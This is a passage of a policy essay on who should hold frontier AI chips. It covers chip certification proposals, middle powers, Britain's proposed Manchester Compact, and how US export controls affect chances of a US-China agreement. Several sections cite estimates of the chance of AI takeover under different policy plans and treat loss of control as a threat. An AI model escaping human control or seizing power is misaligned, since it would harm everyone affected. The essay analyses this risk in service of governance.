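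The partnership is hard to reconcile with the chips agreement. Belfield suggests that chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips only to the partnership for a time, with older chips then going to licensed users in member countries. A certified country outside the partnership, such as Brazil, could follow every rule and still be unable to buy the chips it needed to reach the frontier. Governments that want a country's conduct to determine whether it can hold frontier AI should therefore adopt the agreement without the exclusive sales.

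### What members give and receive

Two months before Belfield's paper, Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on AI law who used to work at OpenAI, proposed a similar bargain that offers more to countries without frontier AI. He named the proposal, *Chips for Peace* (2024), after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Members give | Domestic rules that meet the agency's standards, records of where their chips are, and a refusal to supply states that don't comply | Safety rules for frontier AI, a refusal to supply non-members, and, from the countries that profit most, a contribution to the rest |
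| Members receive | Permission to import advanced chips, and the agency's help with research and access | Access to chips and models, plus benefits such as subsidised AI, reserved computing capacity, training or cash |
| Who checks | The international agency | The organisation's experts, other members, and powerful members' intelligence services |
| Penalty | No advanced chips until the state complies again | Expulsion, and the loss of frontier hardware and software |

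O'Keefe regards the benefits partly as an incentive for countries to accept restrictions. He wants recipient countries to help design them from the start, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. But a country could also take the benefits and then leave the agreement. If the benefit is a subsidised model that runs in an American data centre, the supplier can end the service, but it has no such control over chips in the recipient's own building.

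The recipient has the opposite worry, because the easier it is for a supplier to withdraw a benefit, the riskier it is for a country to depend on it. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) notes that the order of June 2026 cut off governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended them access to its Mythos model.

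### Who certifies and who can revoke

In both proposals an international body judges whether a country complies, but national governments still license the exports. Belfield's agency could certify India, for example, and Washington could still refuse the licence, because his agreement permits sales to compliant states but does not require them. To guarantee access to certified states, supplier countries would have to promise to license sales unless inspectors found a specific violation, which is a much larger concession than joining an agency.

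Neither proposal settles who would vote to revoke a certificate, though O'Keefe wants procedures that check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". One possibility is to let inspectors suspend new shipments at once. The members would then have to confirm or reverse the suspension within, say, 30 days, and neither the accused state nor any single supplier could veto the decision.

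Belfield's agency would inspect particular companies and data centres, whereas a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues would certify whole jurisdictions. An agency could stop chips going to one badly run data centre without much diplomatic trouble. Cutting off a whole country would be harder, but the threat would give its government a stronger reason to police every company.

China could qualify if the rules covered only catastrophic risks, as O'Keefe wants. A country doesn't need to be a democracy to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and Chinese developers already have to test and register their models. But Belfield expects the agency to start without China because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the export controls, and American fears of espionage. He still argues that the plan would be an improvement for China, since it offers a way to loosen the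 controls if Beijing gives verifiable assurances.

The offer will eventually lose value. O'Keefe warns that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the scheme unless China was admitted. Based on forecasts for Huawei, imported chips should remain attractive until at least 2030. After that, Beijing would have much less reason to accept inspectors in exchange for them.

### Importing states

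American policy toward countries such as India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates has so far depended more on negotiation than on common rules. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) draws on dozens of interviews, some in Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh, to describe three strategies.

- **Control** keeps advanced AI within a small club of allies and excludes India and the Gulf states. Its supporters expect dramatic advances soon, and fear that a host government could steal a model or seize a data centre, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.
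- **Diffusion** means selling widely before Chinese companies win the customers. Its supporters often share Ding's view that AI will spread slowly, so they value markets more than a short lead. Saudi Arabia, for example, responded to American limits by working more with Chinese companies, and invested $400 million in the start-up Zhipu AI.
- **Leverage** means selling chips in return for concessions.

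Trading access for concessions resembles certification when the concessions concern AI. A buyer might agree to protect models from theft, report accidents and identify the customers of its data centres. But Winter-Levy points out that Washington could also ask for votes at the United Nations, military bases or a break with Huawei, in which case a country couldn't qualify for access just by being careful with AI. Even after the Emirati company G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, its partner Microsoft complained about how long the export licences took.

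Later recommendations also make access depend on both a state's conduct and its position. CNAS (2025) favours secure data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to keep the Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute. Even a perfectly run data centre could break that condition by being too big. After Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping tiers of countries but treating India, Israel and Poland better. Tiers are simple to administer, but an industry source told Winter-Levy that limits for each country would become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusts each government. Published conditions would cause less offence, because a country could at least see what it had to change.

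The clearest example of a loyalty test is Pax Silica, an American-led framework on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. Its membership extends beyond like-minded democracies. Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). But Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reported on a draft American letter warning the 35 countries that had signed the framework or a related statement that they could not also join China's AI framework. In the state-run Global Times, Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, called this coercive and praised China's own initiatives as open. The praise carries little weight because Beijing is also recruiting countries. The criticism is stronger, because under the draft a country could meet every safety standard and still lose its place for joining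 China's framework.

### What middle powers could bargain with

Middle powers are countries that have substantial economies or technology but can't match American or Chinese AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they could keep a meaningful choice between the two. Proposals differ on how to do this. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies should use the short time they have to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers should concentrate on the race they could win, which is to put other countries' frontier AI to use in their own governments and economies.

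Importing countries' strongest leverage is over the supply chain. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al.) finds that being indispensable to it helps a country in almost any future. It helps most if progress is fast and the best systems are far better than cheap alternatives, because Washington would then have the means and the motive to restrict access. In late 2026 the alternatives were only months behind, so importing countries could still turn to open-weight models. This gave them some bargaining power, which they would lose if the gap widened.

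Supply-chain leverage is also very uneven. The Netherlands has ASML, while Indonesia and Nigeria have nothing comparable. The countries best able to bargain can make a private deal with Washington, and Forethought more or less advises them to. It wants democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States beat China in return for continued access to frontier AI, though it admits that this access is hard to guarantee. A middle-power coalition could win rules that apply to everyone only if the Dutch and Koreans held out for terms that mainly benefit Indonesians and Nigerians. The Dutch and Koreans might do so if they feared that Washington would cut them off next.

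Countries that don't control a chokepoint can offer other services. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals worth about $10 million, suggests that middle powers could evaluate models independently or verify agreements as neutral parties. China would probably rather admit a Brazilian inspector than an American one, but neutral inspectors would have little power over a government that decided to expel them.

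### The Manchester Compact

Britain has the most prominent current proposal for common rules. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, after warning that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

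1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers disclose what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham had already presented Britain as an "honest broker" in September. He hopes for agreement by the G20 summit he will host in Manchester, which *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) dates to November 2027. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia belong to the G20 along with the United States and China, so some importing states would help write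 the rules.

The announcement mentions neither chips nor penalties, so signing the agreement or breaking it wouldn't change a country's access to computing power. Britain couldn't offer much computing power anyway. Its technology secretary noted in April that five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Britain can offer the institute's skill in testing models, which Burnham has opened to other countries.

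Voluntary standards could still be useful later, because Belfield expected his agency to grow out of the work of such institutes. In March, Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, judged that the economics and politics of AI make global coordination "close to impossible" and advised governments to prepare for what they could agree on after a crisis. But in October, its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help other middle powers cooperate. Britain could follow both pieces of advice by having tested standards ready when an accident changes minds in Washington or Beijing.

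### A certified state that breaks the rules

A certified country could import enough chips to match the largest cluster in the world, then expel the inspectors. Suppliers could stop new shipments, but the old chips would keep running. Belfield replies that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete. If leading clusters grow 2.5 times a year, the country's cluster would be only 1/2.5² = 16% as large as the leader's after two years. A government that wants to compete at the frontier therefore has good reason not to expel the inspectors.

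The cluster doesn't become less dangerous, however. If training methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, then two years after the inspectors leave, the same chips could train a model that would have needed nine times as many chips at the start. A government that wanted one particular weapon and didn't care about keeping up could accept the penalty and carry on.

Slow decisions would make this worse. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the revelation. Developers would release several generations of AI models during a comparable delay.

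Belfield mentions a possible remedy, which is to make chips that slow down or stop unless their electronic certificates are regularly renewed. Suppliers could then punish a violation within days, but they could also punish a country that had merely annoyed them, so importers would want the agency to control the certificates. Until such chips exist, it would be safer to certify countries in stages, allowing each a modest number of chips at first and more after each clean inspection.

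### A supplier that fails its own test

The United States could fail the test too. In September 2024, Belfield counted a Biden executive order among the regulations his system could build on. The order required developers to report their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under a strict version of the agreement, the agency might have had to suspend the United States within months of certifying it.

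But nobody could enforce the suspension against the United States, because Nvidia is American and Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. China would be nearly as hard to punish, because it already faces export controls and is building its own chip supply. Withholding chips works only against countries that import them and have something to lose. O'Keefe sees a related danger in governments that are lenient with their own leading companies for national security reasons, or that develop frontier AI themselves.

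That leaves peer pressure, which is how one of O'Keefe's models, the Financial Action Task Force, works. It sets standards against money laundering, and its members assess one another. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant with its standard on identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The United States never appeared on the task force's public list of countries under increased monitoring, while the United Arab Emirates spent two years on it. The list reflects a country's whole record, so the contrast doesn't prove favouritism. The American case does suggest that published criticism can get a powerful state to change its rules, but slowly, and that the state can later reverse the change.

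### Supplier control under another name

Critics can therefore say that common rules would only make the suppliers' power look legitimate. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* uses an idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that states at the hubs of global networks can watch everyone else and cut them off. Belfield's proposal would provide both powers. His chip register could start with reports from six companies, five of them American, and those reports would show Washington where the most important chips go. He accepts that critics may say the agreement is as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

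He replies that the chip controls already reach the whole world and will probably continue, so the realistic comparison is with American discretion. This reply is good, though limited. Malaysia, for example, would be better off with a published standard for getting off a list of risky countries than with a list that officials can change at will.

Suppliers can still ignore their own standards, as nuclear exporters have done. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group later required customers to put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection, which India never did. In 2008 it exempted India anyway, at the urging of the United States. There were respectable arguments for the exemption, but other countries could see that US support had mattered more than the rule.

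An AI agreement would answer the objection better if importing countries could vote on the standards, suppliers had to sell to everyone who met them, and inspectors published their findings on suppliers as well as importers. Washington has shown no interest in giving up that much discretion. It could try the idea on a small scale by promising one country that is not a close ally, such as India, a fixed supply of chips for as long as independent inspectors found that it met the standards.

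## Whether restricting China helps or hinders an agreement with it

Almost every plan for controlling frontier AI includes an agreement with China at some point. Aschenbrenner would offer one once the United States has an overwhelming lead, Belfield would start without China and hope to admit it later, and Scher and colleagues want both countries to stop as soon as they can. When to seek an agreement depends largely on how chip restrictions affect China's willingness to make one. People who have studied this disagree even about whether restrictions make China more or less willing.

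### Leverage and trust

The leverage argument is that Chinese leaders have little reason to accept limits if they expect to win the race or draw level. If they expect to lose, a limit that also binds the United States looks much better. The United States can also offer China chips in return for signing, but only if it hasn't already sold them. Similarly, states usually give up weapons as part of an arms treaty rather than in the hope of getting one later.

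The trust argument is that restrictions make American promises less credible, and an agreement to slow down would require China to rely on those promises for years. Restrictions also support the suspicion that talk of AI safety hides an effort to contain China, which is how China's commerce ministry read Amodei's proposal to slow AI while withholding chips. A government that fears losing a foreign supplier will also pay to replace it, and it then has no reason to make concessions for access to that supplier.

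Chinese history strengthens this argument. In the official account, foreign powers exploited China from the First Opium War until 1949 because it was technologically backward. Leaders who teach that history are unlikely to sign a treaty that keeps China permanently behind the United States. They would probably insist on the same limit for both countries, and the larger the American lead, the more the United States would give up by accepting it.

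### Greenblatt's plans

How much an agreement matters depends on what would happen without one. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has described a range of plans for different levels of political will. Nick Marsh defines four of them in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project. The last column of the table gives the most plausible effect of chip restrictions under each plan.

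| Plan | What happens | What restrictions could do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States, China and others agree to slow AI development and verify that everyone complies | Help or hinder the agreement |
| B | The US government is committed but has no strong agreement. It builds a lead of at least a year, spends it on safety research, and sabotages projects that won't cooperate | Lengthen the lead |
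| C | Companies lead, with little government involvement. At least one of them worries about safety and gathers compute so that it can slow down later | Give that company more time, if its American rivals allow it |
| D | Companies race, and the leader isn't concerned about safety, though a handful of its employees are | Delay China, with little benefit to safety |

*The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies policymakers on AI risk, reports Greenblatt's tentative estimates of the chance that AI takes over, which range from about 45% under Plan D to 7% under Plan A. Greenblatt has since revised these estimates and now expects a smaller reduction in risk. Marsh also thinks Plan A is by far the safest of the four plans, but considers it the least likely and Plan C or D the most likely.

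Sources label the plans differently. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree on a version of Plan A. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, *AI 2040* uses "burn the lead" for Plan C, whereas Marsh uses it for Plan B, and adds a Plan S for shutting everything down. Greenblatt said that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seemed worthwhile.

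### The quarrel over the H200

President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200 chip made this a practical dispute. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended it, arguing that strict controls might not work and would cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. That defence assumed that AI progress had plateaued, but the models of 2026 have shown that it had not.

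Some people who fear superintelligence supported the sales for nearly the opposite reason. They argued that if such systems may be close, the world needs an immediate international pause, and governments should avoid hostile acts that make one harder to negotiate. They were not confident that even a superintelligence built in a democracy would turn out well, so they saw little benefit in the United States building one first.

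Opponents of the sales replied that the controls had been in force since 2022 and had already done their diplomatic damage, so selling chips now would give up the advantage without restoring trust. Supporters thought the sales would restore some trust. They pointed out that markets partly recovered when Trump partly reversed his tariffs in 2025, even though investors knew he might change his mind again. Relations can also recover from much worse. American and Chinese soldiers fought in Korea in the early 1950s, and in 2000 Congress voted to give China permanent normal trade relations.

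They also disagreed about whether the controls are unusual. Rivals ordinarily restrict technology with military uses. The United States doesn't sell China F-35s, for example. Supporters of the sales compared AI chips to oil or steel, which have military uses but mostly serve civilian ones. On that view, the controls treat China as a pariah state although it hasn't done what usually makes a country one, such as invading a neighbour. A country that already gets part of the punishment for starting a war has less reason to avoid one. This argument seems weak for China, which still has a great deal of trade to lose by starting a war.

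The more important disagreement was about how likely each plan was. Opponents of the sales thought Plans B and C were much more likely than Plan A, and doubted that selling chips without getting anything in return would make Plan A more likely. Supporters feared that controls could harm later negotiations. They wanted the United States to propose common rules first and restrict chips only if China refused, so that China would know what the restrictions were for. That order makes sense for a president who wants an agreement, but only a president can choose it. A researcher or legislator has to decide whether to back controls without knowing which plan the government will follow.

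### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose that an agreement is worth 100, no agreement with a large American lead is worth 50, and no agreement with a small lead is worth 30. Suppose also that restrictions produce the large lead but lower the chance of an agreement from 30% to 20%. The expected values are

restricting: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60

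not restricting: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30 = 51

Restricting is better here, even though it makes the best outcome less likely. If the large lead is worth only 35, the value of restricting falls to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 35 = 48, making it the worse choice. The two policies are equal when the large lead is worth 38.75. These numbers are illustrative, and people dispute nearly every one of them.

| Change to the assumptions | Restricting | Not restricting |
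|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 51 |
| The large lead is worth 35 | 48 | 51 |
| The large lead is worth 35, but restrictions raise the chance of agreement to 40% | 61 | 51 |
| Restrictions produce the large lead only half the time | 52 | 51 |
| The large lead is worth 35, and the chance of agreement is 2% with restrictions and 3% without | 36 | 32 |

Aschenbrenner would value a large lead highly, because he expects the leader to use some of it for safety. Katzke and Futerman would give it a low value, perhaps lower than a small lead, because they think it makes war and a seizure of power at home more likely. The fourth row covers whether restrictions produce a large lead at all. After four years of controls, the measured lead was still only a few months, so supporters of restrictions can't assume they will produce a large one.

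The last row explains much of the disagreement over the H200. Someone who thinks an agreement is very unlikely loses little by making it slightly less likely, and so should favour restrictions even if a lead brings only a small benefit.

Greenblatt's original estimates can replace some of the invented values. Suppose the world follows Plan A if there is an agreement and Plan D if there isn't. With a 30% chance of agreement, the risk of an AI takeover is 0.3 × 7% + 0.7 × 45% = 33.6%. If restrictions cut the chance of agreement to 20%, they must also lower the risk without an agreement from 45% to about 40% to keep the overall risk from rising. Restrictions could plausibly do that if they moved the world from Plan D to Plan B, but probably not if American companies kept racing one another.

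The model treats the chance of agreement as a single number, although two governments have to agree. Marsh considers each government separately and concludes that a stronger American position could raise or lower that chance. Suppose an equal limit on AI is worth 50 to each country, and each signs if it expects less than 50 from racing.

| | Racing is worth, to the United States | Racing is worth, to China | Result |
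|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to win | 40 | 55 | China refuses |
| The same, after restrictions | 48 | 42 | Both sign |
| Both already want a deal | 45 | 45 | Both sign |
| The same, after restrictions | 55 | 35 | The United States refuses |

Restrictions on China help reach an agreement if China is the reluctant party, but hinder one if they make the United States reluctant. In September 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes him and argues that the administration should at least discuss the pace of AI development with Beijing. If Bessent is right about China, restrictions should help. But no American government has offered Beijing a mutual pause, so nobody has tested his claim, and Trump's statements suggest that Washington would be reluctant too.

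Fear of the technology could matter more than either country's position in the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse and loss of control, which can create conditions for cooperation. In the table, these dangers would lower the value of racing for both countries at once, which chip restrictions can't do.

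### What China did after each change

The United States loosened its chip policy in December 2025 and tightened it in November 2026, so a natural question is whether these changes affected China's behaviour.

Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December 2025, a few weeks after a trade truce, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, noted reports that Beijing would limit purchases and exclude the chips from its subsidy programmes. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States had received little in return for chips that China didn't want. By the third quarter of 2026, however, Nvidia was making large licensed sales to Chinese companies, so they evidently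 wanted some.

Diplomatic activity on AI also increased after the loosening. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But in October China proposed AI export restrictions of its own, and it kept trying to replace American chips throughout.

China first responded angrily to the new American rule of 16 November 2026. A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reported, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The next day Xi Jinping welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, breaking nearly five decades of precedent, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). By the Chinese account, the two leaders then promised more cooperation on AI.

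On 24 November China passed up an obvious chance to retaliate against an American measure. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that Beijing would keep suspending its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China had imposed that ban in December 2024, the day after Washington took a similar measure by restricting high-bandwidth memory.

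Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing blames the latest restrictions on divisions within the American administration and sees Trump as its best hope of preventing more. If she is right, pressure did make China keener to negotiate, which fits the leverage argument, but China wanted to negotiate an end to the pressure. A Chinese researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the decision on minerals a sign of goodwill. The gesture was cautious, because the previous suspension lasted a year and this one lasts two months. It ends on 27 January 2027, 17 days after the trade truce is due to expire, so China can restore the ban soon if talks go badly.

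These cases can't settle whether restrictions help or hinder an agreement. Chips were one issue among many, including tariffs, minerals, soybeans and Taiwan. The truce that came before the H200 decision may have caused both the sales and the friendlier diplomacy. The evidence of China's reaction to the November rule covers less than three weeks, whereas building a chip industry or losing faith in a rival takes years. Nobody can observe what Beijing would have done if Washington had acted differently. Most importantly, Washington asked for a share of the revenue in return for allowing H200 sales, rather than an AI safety commitment. If it offered chips in exchange for inspections of a few large Chinese data centres, Beijing's response would be much better evidence, even if Beijing refused.

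### What chips can buy

Washington's reversal of its H20 ban in 2025 shows that China has leverage too. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the Trump administration presented the move as a bargaining chip, but also interprets it as a tacit admission that China's pressure through mineral licences and antitrust investigations of American companies works. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* lists Nvidia's renewed sales among several American concessions to which China responded toughly. For example, Beijing sanctioned six more American companies the same day Trump announced progress on TikTok. These responses are evidence against the idea that concessions alone build trust, though Beijing had little reason to be grateful for them if it believed it had forced them.

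Chatham House doubted in April 2026 that chips are a good bargaining tool, and criticised both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating them as something to withhold or trade. Smugglers get around the controls, developers learn to do more with less compute, and countries can benefit substantially from deploying smaller models quickly. All of this reduces what China would concede in exchange for access to chips. Chatham House would add controls on large training runs, on cloud customers, and on who can ask a model which questions, and would have allies apply them together.

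The argument is right that offering China chips gives the United States less leverage than it once did, but it probably understates how much leverage remains. Chinese companies still rent and smuggle American chips on a large scale. But the companies want the chips more than their government does. Beijing has been willing to make its own developers wait so that Huawei has customers, and an offer that appeals to Alibaba may therefore not persuade the officials who would sign a treaty.

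US policy reversals also weaken any offer. A chip sale is worth a lasting concession only if the buyer expects supplies to continue, and the H20 went from legal to banned to legal again within four months. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that China knows the United States could cut it off at any time, and will therefore subsidise its own industry whether the controls are tight or loose. This answers one part of the trust argument well, since strict controls do little to cause an effort that would happen anyway. But it also means looser controls won't keep China dependent, and US leverage will shrink under either policy.

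Marsh would treat chips and chipmaking equipment differently. Controls on chips encourage China to make its own and encourage smuggling, which leaves more chips for inspectors to find under any later agreement. Controls on equipment also encourage Chinese substitutes, but they slow China's chip production in the meantime. Marsh is therefore somewhat more hopeful about restricting equipment while selling chips that can prove where they are or how their owners use them. China would get computing power, and both countries would practice verification.

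Beijing might not want such chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained tracking and remote shutdown functions, which the company denied. Chips that openly reported to an American company would be harder to accept, unless Chinese engineers could inspect the design and the reports went to an agency that both countries trusted.

### Engagement without technology transfer

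The two countries can also work together on safety without settling the dispute over chips. In January 2025, RAND proposed a way to do this based on the history of permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Earlier contact between American and Soviet specialists helped make that possible. Similar sharing with China and Pakistan was harder, partly because their specialists had no such contact with Americans. RAND concludes that American and Chinese AI experts should get to know each other now, even if they have little to agree on yet.

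It would keep most technical work out of these meetings, because methods that make AI safer can also make it more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can teach it American values or the Communist Party's. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips. China's researchers would probably discover most of this themselves, but RAND thinks that even a few months' delay could matter.

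That leaves subjects such as how to manage risks, which abilities should count as a red line, how to run a safety institute, and how developers should report accidents. The United States could learn from China about accident reporting. When RAND wrote, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing how to design it. Talks on these subjects carry less risk but also achieve less, because a shared form for reporting accidents, for example, doesn't slow anyone's AI development.

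Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes regular exchanges between technical specialists in the two governments, with neither side making concessions in return for action by the other. Talks on export controls would proceed separately, so a dispute over chips need not stop officials from warning each other about a dangerous model. Keeping the talks separate gives up the chance to trade chips for safety commitments, at least in the technical exchanges, and people who see export controls as leverage may consider that a waste.

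Beijing would also have to keep AI talks separate from the dispute over chip restrictions. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It could suspend AI talks over chip restrictions in the same way, though it did not do so in November 2026.

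## Why researchers with the same goal give different answers

Dario Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to control frontier AI, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) researchers who drafted the joint halt would give China a veto over it. Both want to prevent an AI catastrophe and have much the same evidence, but they differ over which danger to put first and how far to trust each government. Other researchers also disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and people's views on all these questions vary with where they live and work.

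### Which danger comes first

Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI has little reason to prefer an American superintelligence to a Chinese one, since neither government could control it. Scher and colleagues at MIRI reason this way. A person who fears permanent dictatorship cares a great deal about which government is ahead, while one who fears terrorists can accept any government that guards its models well. People who mostly fear war worry about giving a nuclear power a reason to attack. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, adds a related danger, that a government may mistake an AI system's malfunction for a deliberate attack. (Xiao Qian, whose surname is Xiao, is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.)

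Two people can agree on every probability and still choose different holders. Suppose that a coalition of democracies would bring a 20% chance of losing control of AI and a 10% chance of a lasting dictatorship, and that a joint American and Chinese regime would bring chances of 10% and 25%. If the two disasters are equally bad, the coalition is better, with a total of 30 against 35. If losing control is twice as bad, because it might kill everyone, the totals become

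coalition: 2 × 20 + 10 = 50

joint regime: 2 × 10 + 25 = 45

and the joint regime is better. The preference switches once losing control counts as more than 1.5 times as bad. Better evidence could correct the invented percentages, but it couldn't tell anyone how much worse extinction is than tyranny.

### How soon, and whom to trust

People who think powerful AI may arrive soon disagree about chip export controls. Anthropic expects it by 2028 and wants tighter controls now, while alesziegler, a pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum contributor who is neither American nor Chinese, supported the H200 sales because they thought superintelligence might be close.

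People who consider a long delay also disagree. Jeffrey Ding, writing in ChinAI, sees a delay of a decade or more as a reason to doubt the controls. alesziegler thinks a delay of a century would strengthen the case for them, but not by enough.

Differences in trust explain more of the disagreement. Scott Alexander, who trusts a democracy to handle superintelligence, argues in Astral Codex Ten that anyone who expects AI to matter a great deal should care all the more that free countries have it first. Like Alexander, alesziegler takes superintelligence seriously and prefers the American political system to the Chinese one, but finds confidence in a democracy's superintelligence "wholly unfounded" and trusts nobody to handle the technology.

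Anthropic is closer to Alexander. Its representative Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that chips and chipmaking tools are the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He also said AI companies have a responsibility to put American national security first. That would reassure many Americans, but it gives a researcher in Beijing, or even Ottawa, little reason to trust the company.

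There is little evidence about what researchers in general think. A 2019 survey asked 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. They had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries and Chinese technology companies. The answers suggest some sympathy for international control, but they predate the current models and the chip controls, and they concern organisations rather than states. Nobody seems to have asked American and Chinese safety researchers which states should have frontier AI. If someone did, the Chinese respondents might not feel free to answer.

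### Where people live and work

According to *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, Zilan Qian, a programme associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals or assumed that those people supported the controls. She asks why people "so naturally think a person from China will help." The essay replies that "we absolutely should not expect such help," but maintains that the controls still reduce existential risk.

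The reply is right about the help, and bias is only part of the reason. An American who casually asks a Chinese researcher to assist with export controls may not realise how much he is asking. The researcher would be helping a foreign government take computing power from colleagues and former classmates, and could also be taking a legal risk. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. Its drafters probably weren't thinking of academic research, but a cautious person still wouldn't want to risk breaking it.

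Qian argues more broadly in *Bridge or Border* that forcing scientists to choose between the United States and China damages safety, because it will leave the world less able to withstand shared threats. This could be true even if export controls also reduce risk, so her argument and the essay's partly concern different effects of the same policy.

Location also affects which dangers people discuss. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, says China's AI community focuses more on building useful applications and less on when AI will match people or begin improving itself. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, finds that Americans mostly debate safety versus speed, while Chinese officials weigh speed against the party's control of information and social order. Some Chinese researchers study loss of control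 over AI, but Lee thinks they have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

A Chinese and an American researcher can both endorse "AI safety" and have quite different policies in mind. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, but in English the two words have been diverging in meaning, and American institutions have been replacing "safety" with "security". China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* explains that "safety" suggests a risk that everyone shares, while "security" suggests an advantage over someone else.

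The table shows how these views combine in practice.

| Who | Main danger | When powerful AI arrives | Whom they trust | Based in | Preferred holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A Chinese lead | Late 2020s | The American government | United States | The United States, with allies in a supporting role |
| Chhabra, for Anthropic | Repression and misuse by the Chinese Communist Party | By 2028 | Democracies | United States | The United States and its allies |
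| Hendrycks and colleagues | A rival's superintelligence, controlled or not | Possibly soon | No government, so they rely on threats | United States | The United States and China, each deterring the other |
| Scher and colleagues | Loss of control | Uncertain, possibly soon | No government alone | United States | The United States and China, halting together |
| Belfield | Accidents and misuse by unregulated developers | No firm date | Governments that accept inspection | Britain | Any state that follows common rules |
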